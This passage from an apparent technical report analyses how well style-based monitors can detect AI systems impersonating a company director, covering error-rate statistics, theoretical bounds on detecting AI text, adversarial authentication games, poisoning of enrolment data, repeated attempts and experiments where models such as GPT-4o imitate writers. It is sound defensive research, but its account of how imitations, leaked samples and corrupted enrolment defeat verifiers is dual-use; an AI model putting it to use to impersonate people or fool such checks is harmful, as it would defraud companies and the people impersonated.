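Unequal costs also change the worst case. Brümmer and colleagues replace the EER in their bound with the cost at the threshold where C_R × FRR equals C_A × FAR. That threshold could be at any point on the curve, depending on the ratio of the costs, so a company would need the whole curve to calculate its own guarantee.

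Many operators fix one of the error rates to avoid estimating P and the costs. Brümmer and colleagues see no advantage in this beyond apparent simplicity. A threshold that gives an FAR of 1% on one data set can give a different FAR on the next, and a badly chosen FAR does as much harm as a badly chosen P or cost.

Their criticism is right in principle, but a company may have almost no idea how often people impersonate its director. It has plenty of the director's real messages, so it can at least set a threshold that keeps false alarms manageable. It should then work out what that choice implies. In the example, assuming normal scores with equal spreads, a threshold with an FRR of 0.1% would reduce false alarms to about 100 but miss about 15 of the 100 impersonations. That threshold minimises the expected cost only if a missed impersonation costs about 14 times as much as a false alarm.

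### Equal EERs with different curves

Two monitors with the same EER can perform quite differently at the threshold a company needs. Suppose both monitors' impostor scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The narrow monitor's genuine scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide monitor's average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. At a threshold of 2, each has an FAR and an FRR of Φ(−2), so both have an EER of 2.3%.

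| Operating point | Narrow monitor | Wide monitor |
|---|---|---|
| FAR fixed at 0.1% | FRR 18% | FRR 7% |
| Equal error rates | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| FRR fixed at 0.1% | FAR 18% | FAR 57% |

A company that must keep impostors out would choose the wide monitor, but one that must avoid blocking real messages would choose the narrow one, because the wide monitor would let in more than half the impostors if it were set to avoid blocking real messages.

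If both kinds of error are equally bad and 99.9% of messages are genuine, accepting everything gives an error rate of 0.1%. The narrow monitor could cut that to about 0.05%, but the wide monitor couldn't improve on it. The wide monitor's genuine scores are so spread out that even the most suspicious score is only about 800 times as likely to occur for an impersonation as for a genuine message, which isn't enough to outweigh 999 genuine messages for every impersonation.

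Yingzi Du and Chein-I Chang make the same point in SPIE's *Rethinking the effective assessment of biometric systems*. They compare two systems whose ROC curves cross and that have the same EER, and they prefer one for high-security sites and the other for consumer electronics.

The system with the lower EER can even be the worse one. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems*, by Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, compares Touchalytics, which recognises people by how they use a touchscreen, with a system based on the SVC2004 signature data. The signature system has the lower EER, 18.5% against 19.8%. But at an FAR of 10%, it accepts only 60% of genuine attempts, while Touchalytics accepts 80%. Sugrim and colleagues also surveyed 35 papers proposing authentication systems. Fewer than half reported a ROC curve, and seven compared systems directly by the EER or another single-number summary.

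### Averages over many people

Testers often pool the trials of many principals and report one EER. Suppose a monitor protects 100 people, with an FAR of 1% for 95 of them and 21% for the other five. The average FAR is 2%. If the director is one of the five, an impostor posing as the director gets through at about ten times the average rate.

Pooling can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose the director's scores match the worked example, but the finance chief writes in a more conventional style, so genuine and impostor messages under the chief's name both score 2 points higher. With a separate threshold for each person, the EER is 6.7% for both. With a shared threshold of 2.5, the pooled EER is 15.7%, and the monitor rejects 31% of the director's real messages and accepts 31% of messages impersonating the finance chief.

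Speaker recognition researchers have long used animal names for people who cause unusual numbers of errors. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, define the types as follows:

- Sheep are ordinary speakers, whom systems recognise well.
- Goats are hard to recognise, so they account for many false rejections.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, in the sense that a randomly chosen speaker is unusually likely to pass as one of them.
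- Wolves are unusually likely to pass as other people.

Doddington and colleagues looked for these types in the results of NIST's 1998 speaker evaluation. To remove differences caused by equipment, they used only female speakers on one type of telephone microphone. Scores differed between speakers by more than chance would explain, in both genuine and impostor trials. The quarter of speakers who were most like goats caused 75% of the false rejections. That figure is based on very few errors, since the FRR was 1% and the data contained only 535 genuine trials. The statistical tests on the scores are stronger evidence that speakers differ.

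The rankings for goats and lambs appeared unrelated, although only 39 speakers had enough data to compare. A principal whom the monitor recognises easily could therefore still be easy to impersonate. Doddington and colleagues also cite a finding from the 1997 evaluation that, at the same FRR, the FAR changed by a factor of nine between random selections of speakers.

They doubt that the animals are distinct classes and think speakers more likely vary along a continuum. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, go further and call the idea inconsistent. In their twelve tests of iris recognition on one database, which people or templates counted as wolves and goats depended on the system's settings. They also argue that a match between two irises works equally well in both directions, so calling one the wolf and the other the lamb is arbitrary.

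This objection is weaker for writing, where a monitor compares a short message with a large enrolment and the two sides aren't interchangeable. But with any monitor, the dependence on settings means a company can't look up whether its director is a lamb. It has to measure the director's FAR on the monitor it will use. The lambs in these studies were also easy targets for people who weren't trying to imitate them. Experiments with language models have since measured how much writers differ when the imitation is deliberate.

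A system with a very low EER can still have errors that are spread unevenly across users. In *SoK*, Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested systems that recognise a person's palm from its effect on Wi-Fi signals. They measured unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same error rate and approaches 100% when one person has all the errors. A neural network had an EER of 0.14% and a Gini coefficient of 55% for false acceptances. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had twice the EER, 0.28%, but a lower Gini coefficient of 40%. The best threshold also varied much more from user to user with the neural network.

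Braga and colleagues conclude that tuning a system for the lowest average error can concentrate the risk on a few people. Some of this concentration could be due to chance, because a few errors can't be spread evenly over many users.

Uneven errors matter even more when a monitor checks a series of messages. If errors are random and independent, an FAR of 5% gives an impostor almost no chance of getting ten messages in a row accepted, but if the monitor always accepts the same 5% of impostors, those impostors can continue indefinitely. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* reports that such systematic errors are very common across 16 biometric data sets, although most papers give only average error rates.

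The choice of impostors affects the result even with a single principal. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion* (2026) describes a system that recognises a typist from finger pressure and hand movements recorded by a glove. The test used one genuine user and nine impostors, and the error rate varied widely between impostors. The error rate for any one of them would have been a poor guide to the rates for the others. Testing a message monitor against a single AI system has the same weakness.

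### How many trials a low error rate needs

In the glove study, averaging the scores over more keystrokes lowered the mean EER from 1.55% to 0.18%. With the most keystrokes averaged, the system made no errors against six of the nine impostors. Each of those tests had about 3,950 scores, so the smallest nonzero error rate it could measure was about 0.025%. The study acknowledges that its lowest averages increasingly reflect the size of the test set.

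A test with no errors still gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If the true FAR is p, the chance of seeing no false acceptances in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N. With 100 trials and no false acceptances, the true FAR could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no false acceptances.

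Estimating a false acceptance rate (FAR) as low as 0.1% takes even more trials. Brümmer and de Villiers say that the 30-error rule works well in practice, and at that rate it requires about 30,000 impostor trials. They developed their toolkit after NIST changed its 2010 evaluation to put far more weight on false acceptances. NIST had underestimated how many trials the new evaluation would need. Researchers made up the shortfall by pairing more speakers with one another, since the number of possible impostor pairs grows with the square of the number of speakers.

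Pairs that share a person aren't independent, though. If one person is easy to imitate, many impostor pairs that include them will produce errors together. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied this problem with simulated data and face recognition. In one simulation, they gave two algorithms the same true FAR of 10% and tested them on 50 people with five images each. Several common methods produced confidence intervals so narrow that a tester could have wrongly concluded one algorithm was worse.

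That design yields 30,625 impostor pairs. If none of them produced a false acceptance, the Wilson interval, a standard formula that treats the pairs as independent, would put the upper limit on the FAR at about 0.013%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a version that adjusts for shared identities. With no errors to show how strongly the pairs are related, this version treats them as only 25 independent trials, and the upper limit becomes about 13%. This is deliberately cautious, but much safer than assuming 30,625 independent trials. Resampling methods, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test data, don't solve the problem when errors are very rare. If the data contain no errors, every redrawn set also contains none.

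A test of one director's monitor has a similar problem, because messages from the same AI system tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester collects 300 imitations from each of ten AI systems, and the monitor rejects all 3,000. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the FAR. If the outcomes for messages from the same system have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 messages provide only as much information as about 97 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3%. Even an unlimited number of imitations from the same ten systems would provide only as much information as 100 independent messages, so the tester would have to include more AI systems to lower the bound much.

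## What theory says when the impostor chooses its outputs

The guarantees above hold only while impostors keep scoring as they did in the test. In the original worked example, impostor scores average 0, genuine scores average 3 and the threshold is 1.5. Suppose an AI system studies the director's emails and imitates them well enough to raise its average score to 1.5, with the same spread. Half its messages then score above the threshold, so the FAR rises from 6.7% to 50%, while the FRR stays at 6.7%.

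This is not visible in the genuine traffic and is barely visible in the number of alarms. If 100 of 100,000 messages are impersonations, the monitor used to raise about 6,767 alarms and now raises about 6,724. The number of false alarms varies by more than that from one batch to the next.

| Average impostor score | FAR at the old threshold | EER after a new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
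| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 2.5 | 84.1% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 50.0% |

A tester who obtained the new imitations could move the threshold to 2.25, where both error rates are 22.7%. The monitor would then reject more than three times as many of the director's real messages as before.

The likelihood ratios also become inaccurate. For a score of 2.5, a monitor calibrated on the old impostors would still report odds of 20 to 1 in the director's favour, but the true odds are now about 1.5 to 1.

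### A limit that applies to every monitor

The 22.7% is the best EER for one way of scoring messages, and another monitor might detect something the imitator missed. To find the limit for any monitor, theorists compare the two distributions of messages instead of the scores. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of messages. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no message could come from both.

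The relevant set here is the messages that the monitor accepts. A genuine message falls in that set with probability 1 − FRR, and an impostor's message does so with probability FAR. The difference between those probabilities can't exceed TV, so

FAR + FRR ≥ 1 − TV.

At the equal-error threshold both rates are the EER, which gives

EER ≥ (1 − TV)/2.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the same quantity from an ideal detector that is given the probability of every text under each source and always picks the likelier source. It errs whenever a text came from the less likely source. If both sources are equally common, adding up those errors over all possible texts gives an average error rate of (1 − TV)/2. Error-free detection is possible only if no text could come from both sources.

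For two normal distributions with equal spreads, the limit equals the EER. The TV between the scores is 0.87 when the separation is 3 and 0.55 when it is 1.5. In other cases the EER can be higher than the limit. Suppose half the director's messages are routine approvals and half are personal, and the impostor sends only perfect copies of the routine kind. TV is 0.5, so the limit is 25%. But the monitor can't distinguish the impostor's routine messages from the director's. If it accepts every personal message and a random third of the routine ones, the two error rates are equal, at 33%.

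A test can show that TV is large but not that it is small. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier that separates two kinds of text proves they differ, while one that fails may just be a poor classifier. An EER of 22.7% proves that TV is at least about 0.55, but TV could be larger, because a better monitor might lower the EER.

### The dispute over detecting AI text

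Most of the recent debate about this bound concerns detectors of AI-generated text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied it to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. They proved that the AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.2, no detector can do better than 0.68. They also calculated that catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. The theorem covers any two distributions, and one of their examples is a model that an adversary has trained to mimic a particular set of people.

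Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that TV shrinks as models improve. Because there are too many possible long texts to estimate TV directly, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group and compared the resulting sequences. The estimated distance between web text and the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell as the model's size increased.

This is weak evidence about impersonation. Sorting words into groups can hide differences between two distributions but can't add any, so the true distance may be much larger than the distance between the grouped distributions, and may not fall when that distance does. A model could also get closer to web text in general without getting closer to any one person. Experiments are needed to determine how closely language models can copy a particular writer.

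*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) connects the bound to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). This is useful because ordinary language-model training reduces a loss that differs from the KL divergence only by a constant.

It also shows why length matters so much. Imagine an imitator whose divergence from the director is 0.001 per token. Over a whole message these divergences add up:

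| Message length | Total KL divergence | Highest possible TV | Lowest possible EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.02 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 500 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2,000 tokens | 2 | 1 | 0% |

No monitor could detect this imitator well from its 20-token approvals. At 2,000 tokens, the inequality no longer rules out a good monitor, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues mainly by arguing that more evidence makes detection easier. As a detector gets more independent samples from the same source, the TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, unless the two distributions are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues say the number of samples a detector needs is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample.

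In the worked example, averaging the scores of N independent messages multiplies the separation by √N. Four messages from the improved impostor bring the separation back from 1.5 to 3, and the EER back to 6.7%. If the TV for one message is only 0.1, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.25, reaching a separation of 3 takes 144 messages. Halving the TV would roughly quadruple that number, and against a perfect imitator more messages don't help.

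In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when the classifier judged two texts from the same source instead of a single text. Automatic paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%, but longer texts still improved it. They also extended their theorem to samples that depend on one another, and found that a detector then needs more samples.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when somebody makes the distributions more similar, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much a detector can learn from whatever difference remains. Both groups accept the inequality but differ on how much text they expect the detector to have.

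A company checking payment instructions often can't wait for more messages. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of what makes AI text detectable, recommends joining separate posts by the same author. That works for a social media account run entirely by one bot, but it works badly for a mailbox with one forged instruction among nine genuine messages. In the worked example, averaging all ten scores gives an EER of 41% for detecting the improved impostor, compared with 22.7% for scoring the forged message alone.

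Garland raises a different objection, that the early theory treats human writing as one known distribution. A university that checks a single essay usually doesn't know how that student writes, so its detector has to work for every kind of student. If the AI output is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of some student's natural style, and the university caps every student's false accusation rate at 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

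Enrolment largely removes this problem for a company, since it has years of the director's writing. But the company doesn't know how the impostor writes, and the same inequality applies with the roles reversed. If the company wants an FAR of at most 1% against every possible impostor, and the closest one has a TV distance of 0.5 from the director, the monitor can accept at most 51% of the director's real messages. The closest impostor may well be one that nobody has tested.

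### A game with leaked samples

How close an impostor can get depends partly on how much of the principal's output it has seen. Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks*, studied this as a game between an authenticator and an attacker. Three numbers define it:

- k is the number of enrolled samples that the authenticator has.
- n is the number of samples that anyone claiming to be the principal must present.
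- m is the number of leaked samples that the attacker has.

The game starts with a principal drawn at random from a known population. The authenticator studies the k enrolled samples and commits to a decision rule. The attacker studies the m leaked samples and produces n fakes. Neither player sees the other's samples. The authenticator tries to maximise 1 − (FAR + FRR)/2, which is its accuracy when half the claims are genuine.

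The attacker may use any method and any amount of computing power. Mor and colleagues argue that, given how fast generative models are improving, a defender can safely assume only that an attacker lacks information. They prove that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The defender is therefore guaranteed at least the equilibrium accuracy against any attacker with m leaked samples.

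If n ≤ m, that guarantee is 50%, no better than chance, because the attacker can present n of the leaked samples. These came from the principal and the authenticator hasn't seen them before, so they have the same distribution as n fresh ones, and a larger enrolment doesn't help the authenticator tell them apart.

If n > m, the attacker has to make up samples. Mor and colleagues solved this case for normally distributed samples with a known spread and an unknown average. Drawing n new samples from a normal distribution centred on the leaked samples' average is the obvious attack, but it adds unnecessary error because the new samples' average will differ randomly from the leaked one.

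The best attacker removes that error. It draws n samples of random noise, then shifts them all by the same amount so that their average equals the leaked average. The variation among the fakes looks just like the variation among genuine samples, so the authenticator can detect them only by their average. With one feature whose variance is 1, the difference between a genuine claimant's average and the enrolled average has variance 1/n + 1/k. For the attacker, the variance is 1/m + 1/k, which is larger because m is smaller than n. The authenticator's best rule is to accept the claim if the claimant's average is close enough to the enrolled average.

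If m = 1, n = 10 and there is enough enrolled data to make 1/k negligible, the genuine difference has variance 0.1 and the attacker's has variance 1. The most accurate rule accepts differences of up to about 0.51, which gives an FRR of 11%, an FAR of 39% and an accuracy of 75%. If the threshold were set to make the two error rates equal, both would be about 27%. If each sample has ten independent features, the authenticator can add up the squared differences, and its accuracy rises to 99% because the attacker is unlikely to be lucky with all ten.

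The advantage disappears as more samples leak. With n still at 10 and a very large enrolment, the best accuracies are:

| Leaked samples (m) | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99% |
| 2 | 68% | 96% |
| 5 | 58% | 78% |
| 9 | 51% | 55% |
| 10 or more | 50% | 50% |

The number of enrolment samples matters when few samples have leaked. With ten features and one leaked sample, cutting enrolment to a single sample reduces accuracy from 99% to 74%. That is still well above chance, and Mor and colleagues found that the authenticator can beat chance even when the attacker has more samples than it does.

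They also tested the idea on faces. ArcFace, then a leading face-verification system, was given five enrolled images of each person and had to judge whether another set of five showed the same person. It was 99.8% accurate against zero-effort impostors, who presented real photographs of somebody else. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the attacker repeated a single leaked photograph five times, and to 52.6% against a neural network trained as the attacker. An authenticator trained against such attackers scored 89.7%, 83.7% and 82.2% on the same three tests. ArcFace was therefore close to useless against an adaptive impostor. Training against attackers avoided most of that loss in accuracy, but led to more errors on zero-effort impostors.

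### How well the game fits writing

The replay result matters for a message monitor because anyone who corresponds with the director has hundreds of leaked samples. But an impostor can't get money sent to a new account by replaying an old email, because the email wouldn't contain the new account number. The impostor could instead change the account number in a real payment instruction, and a monitor that looks only at style would probably accept it. A company with a full archive could search for near-copies of old messages. The authenticator in the game can't do this, because it never sees the leaked samples.

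The game also assumes independent samples, and Mor and colleagues left dependent samples for future work. Ten emails in one thread share a subject and a mood, so the monitor learns less about the director from them than from ten unrelated emails. But a thread also gives an impostor more chances to make a mistake, because a reply has to fit what the director said last week, which an impostor with only a few scattered emails may not know. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

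The game also assumes that both players know what family of distributions the principal belongs to. When the distributions are normal, the players know the spread of every feature but, before seeing any samples, nothing about the averages. Writing style has no agreed list of features, so a monitor gains if it measures something the attacker hasn't thought of, and loses if the attacker has matched exactly the features it measures. A language model also starts with a good idea of how finance directors write, so it needs fewer leaked samples than the normal-distribution case suggests. For these reasons, the 99% figure for ten features shouldn't be used to predict how well a monitor that measures ten features of writing style would do.

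The game also has no secret, and a writing style can't be kept secret the way a key can. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) analyses the case where sender and receiver do share a secret key. Its scheme limits an impersonator's chance of success to about 2^(−H), where H is the key's entropy in bits. A random 20-bit key would give about one chance in a million. Such schemes are usually weak because each use of the key can leak information about it, but the paper shows how noise in the channel can keep that leakage small.

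Schnell suggests changing what the verifier observes instead of analysing the same text further. The easiest way for the company to do this is to telephone the director. A verifier who can ask questions can pick ones that a real and a false author would answer differently, choosing each new question based on the answers so far. The TV bound still applies to the whole exchange, but the questioner can now partly influence the TV. A signed record of how a message was produced also adds evidence that the text lacks, although a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true or complete.

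### Limits on editing, and tampering with the enrolment

An older line of theory limits what the attacker may change instead of what it knows. In Barni and Tondi's *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013), a defender uses a training sequence from a particular source to decide whether another sequence of symbols came from that source. The attacker takes a sequence from a different source and edits it to pass, keeping the average change per symbol below a set limit. The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs.

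Barni and Tondi require the FRR to shrink exponentially as the sequences get longer, rather than setting it equal to the FAR, and then work out whether the FAR can also shrink to zero. They prove that, for very long sequences, the defender has a rule that is best whatever the attacker does. A company in this position could choose its rule without collecting impostor samples, which it would need to find an EER threshold.

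Whether the rule works depends on the attacker's source. Some sources are so similar to the principal's that the permitted edits can remove the difference. Barni and Tondi call the set of such sources the indistinguishability region. Suppose the director signs 80% of emails "Regards" and the rest "Best", while an AI system uses each half the time. If the attacker may change 30% of its sign-offs, it can match the director's frequencies exactly. With a limit of 20% it can't, and the rule will detect it given a long enough series of emails.

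This limit is harder to interpret for a language model, which can reword every sentence and keep the meaning but can't change the instruction the message is meant to deliver. The attacker in Mor and colleagues' game has no such constraint, so the game may underestimate how well an impostor can be detected when the message must contain something the director would never write.

In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) also let the attacker insert fake samples into the training data. The defender knows what share of the data may be fake, but not which samples are fake. An attacker could do this to a company whenever it re-enrols the director.

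The sign-off example shows how this can leave a monitor unable to detect an impostor. Suppose 230 of 1,000 enrolled emails are fakes, all signed "Best", and 616 of the 770 real ones are signed "Regards". The company would see almost the same total, 615, if the director had signed "Regards" only half the time (about 385 of the 770) and all 230 fakes had also been signed "Regards". The company can't tell these two situations apart, so to avoid rejecting a genuine director in either one, it has to accept emails that use "Regards" half the time, which is how often the AI system uses it without any editing.

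Barni and Tondi call the share of fakes at which this happens the blinding corruption level. It is about 23% here if the attacker can only add emails. If the attacker can replace real emails of its choice, 15% is enough, because each replacement also removes true evidence. Both figures assume very long sequences and a monitor that counts nothing else. Keeping a fixed set of verified emails in every enrolment would at least stop an attacker from replacing those emails.

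### Repeated attempts

An impostor that fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability f, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. At an FAR of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 50% in 35 attempts and about 90% in 114.

An AI system could instead send one forged instruction to each of 35 companies. It would have the same even chance of getting at least one through, and no company would see more than one failed attempt.

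The formula overestimates the risk if an impostor sends 35 slight variations of one bad imitation, because the monitor will probably reject them all. An impostor that learns something from each rejection can succeed more often than the formula predicts. It can also submit inputs unlike the messages in the test, such as random ones.

In *Authentication With a Guessing Adversary*, Naghibi, Oechtering and Skoglund (2015) calculated how many guesses the best possible guesser needs on average. Their system stores a sequence of measurements and accepts any guess close enough to it. They used earlier results on guessing by Arikan and Merhav to show that the average number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If a system stores 100 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and tolerates ten mismatches, the average is over 10^16.

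Naghibi and colleagues extended the result to an adversary with side information, such as an imperfect copy of the enrolled data. In this case, the average number of guesses can be badly misleading. If the copy gets each of the 100 features right with probability 90%, the average is still in the millions, but submitting the copy unchanged works 58% of the time. Rare cases in which the copy is unusually bad account for nearly all of the average. A company that stands to lose money on the first success should ignore the average and look at the chance of success within the number of attempts it allows.

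Limiting attempts defends effectively against plain repetition. If the company requires a telephone call after three rejections, an impostor with a 2% chance per attempt succeeds only about 6% of the time. But anyone could then force the director to use the telephone by sending three clumsy forgeries.

### Which changes a new test can repair

Impostor scores can stop matching those from the test because of slow drift, a sudden change of generator or deliberate adaptation. Measuring the EER again works well for drift, less well for a new generator and poorly for adaptation.

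Slow drift might come from gradual improvements in the AI tools impostors use. If the average impostor score rises by 0.1 a month, the FAR at the old threshold goes from 6.7% to 11.5% in three months. A quarterly test would detect this before it became serious. Quarterly tests can also handle gradual changes in the director's own style if the company updates the enrolment as well.

If the generator changes suddenly, the old EER could be accurate on the day before a new model's release and wrong the day after, without warning. If the new model raises the average impostor score from 0 to 1.5 at once, the FAR is 50% until somebody tests the new model. The new test gives the right EER for that model only if the tester has access to the model and knows that impostors are using it. No test would include a model that an impostor had trained privately on the director's emails. Schnell describes detectors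 of AI text as facing "two moving families" of distributions, because human writers also change their habits.

With deliberate adaptation, the impostor's next move depends on what the company does. In the worked example, the company responds to the improved impostor by moving the threshold to 2.25. The impostor then improves its imitation until its average score is 2.25 too, and the company tests again:

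| Average impostor score | FAR before the new test | New threshold | New EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 2.25 | 22.7% |
| 2.25 | 50% | 2.63 | 35.4% |
| 2.63 | 50% | 2.81 | 42.6% |

Every EER in the table is correct for the impostor the company had just tested, but none predicts the FAR that follows. By the last row, the monitor is rejecting 43% of the director's real messages.

The impostor may not be able to keep this up, because it may run out of leaked samples, use up its permitted attempts, or be unable to change the message further without losing its purpose. A lasting guarantee would have to come from limits like these. Mor and colleagues' authenticator commits to its rule before the attacker responds, so the accuracy they calculate allows for the attacker's best reply. But to use that figure, the company would need to know how many of the director's messages the impostor has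 read, which it can't find out by testing the monitor.

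## Experiments with language models prompted to imitate a writer

The simplest way to imitate the director with a language model is to paste in a few of the director's old emails and ask for a new one in the same style. The impostor needs no technical skill and no knowledge of the monitor. Several researchers have tried this with ordinary people's writing. The share of imitations accepted ranged from almost none to almost all, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

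### Rewriting a stranger's email

Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and asked it to rewrite a text by somebody else. They used emails by 76 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail became public after its collapse, along with text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60. Within each collection GPT-4o always rewrote the same source text, so the imitations differed in style but hardly at all in subject. Zeng and Nini compared four ways of prompting:

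- A single sentence told the model to make the text look like the target's work.
- The model first wrote detailed instructions for itself, usually a checklist of the target's habits, and then followed them.
- The prompt cast the model as a specialist mimic and listed features to watch, such as punctuation, modal verbs and misspellings.
- The model drafted three plans, voted for the best, wrote five versions from it and voted again.

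Six verifiers then scored the results. N-gram tracing looks for short character sequences that also occur in the target's known writing. The ranking-based impostors method checks whether a text resembles the target's writing more than it resembles other people's. LambdaG, which Barlow and colleagues also used, compares grammar. The other three, AdHominem, STAR and LUAR, are neural networks. LUAR turns each text into a list of numbers, and its developers trained it on Reddit posts to give texts by the same person more similar lists than texts by different people.

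Most of the calibrated likelihood ratios pointed to a different author, so the imitations largely failed. AdHominem did worst, with scores so close to zero that they favoured neither the same author nor a different one. The elaborate prompts did not consistently work better than the single-sentence prompt. The verifiers rejected imitation tweets most firmly and imitation emails least firmly, which is a drawback for a company worried about email.

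Zeng and Nini also compared these results with how often each verifier rejected genuine texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for GPT-4o's imitations than for other employees' emails, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These differences partly reflect how poorly the verifiers rejected other employees' emails. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR can have rejected at most about 59% of those emails and must have accepted at least 41%. At that threshold, an email written normally by a colleague would have been more likely to pass as the director's than GPT-4o's imitation.

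LambdaG and the impostors method, by contrast, rejected slightly fewer imitations than texts by human impostors in all three collections. Whether the imitations were easier or harder to detect than human impostors therefore depended on the verifier.

### Why an imitation can look less like the target than a stranger does

Zeng and Nini suspect that GPT-4o's imitations were detectable because their vocabulary was too varied. They cut all the texts to the same length and measured lexical diversity in three ways. The type–token ratio divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words, so the five-word message "Fine, thanks. Fine by me." scores 0.8. Entropy measures how unpredictable the words are. The third measure is the text's compressed size, which is smaller for repetitive text. GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the targets' own writing on all three measures in every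 collection.

People repeat favourite phrases and sentence patterns when they write. N-gram tracing works by finding those repetitions, so an imitation with too few of them stands out. Zeng and Nini masked content words before running n-gram tracing, so GPT-4o's grammar and function words must also have lacked the targets' repetitions. LUAR and STAR were given the full text, and it is hard to tell which features they used.

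An impostor might be able to remove this clue by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's temperature at its default. Lowering it would make the output more repetitive, but the model wouldn't necessarily repeat the director's words.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found a similar effect with a different model. Sawant asked Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate 50 bloggers, then used LUAR to compare five imitations with five real posts at a time. Similarity averaged 0.756 between sets of real posts by the same blogger and 0.626 between sets by different bloggers. The imitations scored only 0.484 without any information about the blogger and 0.508 with five sample posts. On average, Qwen's imitations resembled a blogger's posts less than another blogger's posts did.

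The samples still had an effect. When Sawant compared imitations with one another, two sets imitating the same blogger looked more alike than two sets imitating different bloggers about 92% of the time. Qwen adjusted its style for each target, though its imitations still had some traits in common.

Sawant's result warrants some caution. The model was fairly small, and Sawant compressed it to run on a single desktop-class chip. The real posts dated from 1999 to 2004 and included oddities such as lists of links, whereas Qwen wrote two or three tidy paragraphs from a summary, so some of the gap may come from the difference in format. The agreement with Zeng and Nini is also weaker evidence than two fully independent results would be, because both studies' main figures came from the same verifier, LUAR.

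Sawant got nearly the opposite result with a second monitor, the language model GLM-4, which judged whether the same person could have written both texts in a pair. It accepted 7% of pairs by different bloggers and 30% of pairs by the same blogger, but 36% of the imitations that Qwen produced with the most detailed prompt. It even accepted 22% of the texts that Qwen wrote with no information about the blogger.

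Part of the reason may be that each imitation covered the same subject as the real post that GLM-4 compared it with. GLM-4 had instructions to ignore the topic, but information leaking from the real post clearly affected its judgments. In an earlier version of the test, the prompt included the real post's first sentence instead of a neutral summary, and GLM-4 accepted half of the texts written without any other information about the blogger.

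### Imitations that share the target's subject

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of subject matter. The researchers used writing by 400 everyday authors: journalists, Enron employees, Reddit users and bloggers. For each real text, one model wrote a summary, and an imitating model then wrote a version from the summary and five other samples of the author's work. The six imitators included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Two verifiers, trained by the researchers for this task, judged whether the imitation and the real text had the same author. The table gives the range across models, and only four of the six were also tested without samples.

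| Genre | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Enron emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Subject matter seems to explain why the email row differs from the results of Zeng and Nini, who used the same company's emails and also tested GPT-4o. The last column shows that the verifiers accepted about 85% of emails by models that had never seen the author's writing, so those models can't have been copying the author's style. They were writing about the same events as the real email, and the verifiers apparently counted this overlap as evidence of a shared author. Zeng and Nini's imitations lacked this advantage because they kept the subject of somebody else's email.

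Which test is closer to real fraud depends on what the impostor knows. A stranger's request for an urgent payment resembles Zeng and Nini's case. Someone who has broken into the director's mailbox can write about a real deal, with the right names and figures, which is a good reason to mask content words, as Barlow and colleagues did.

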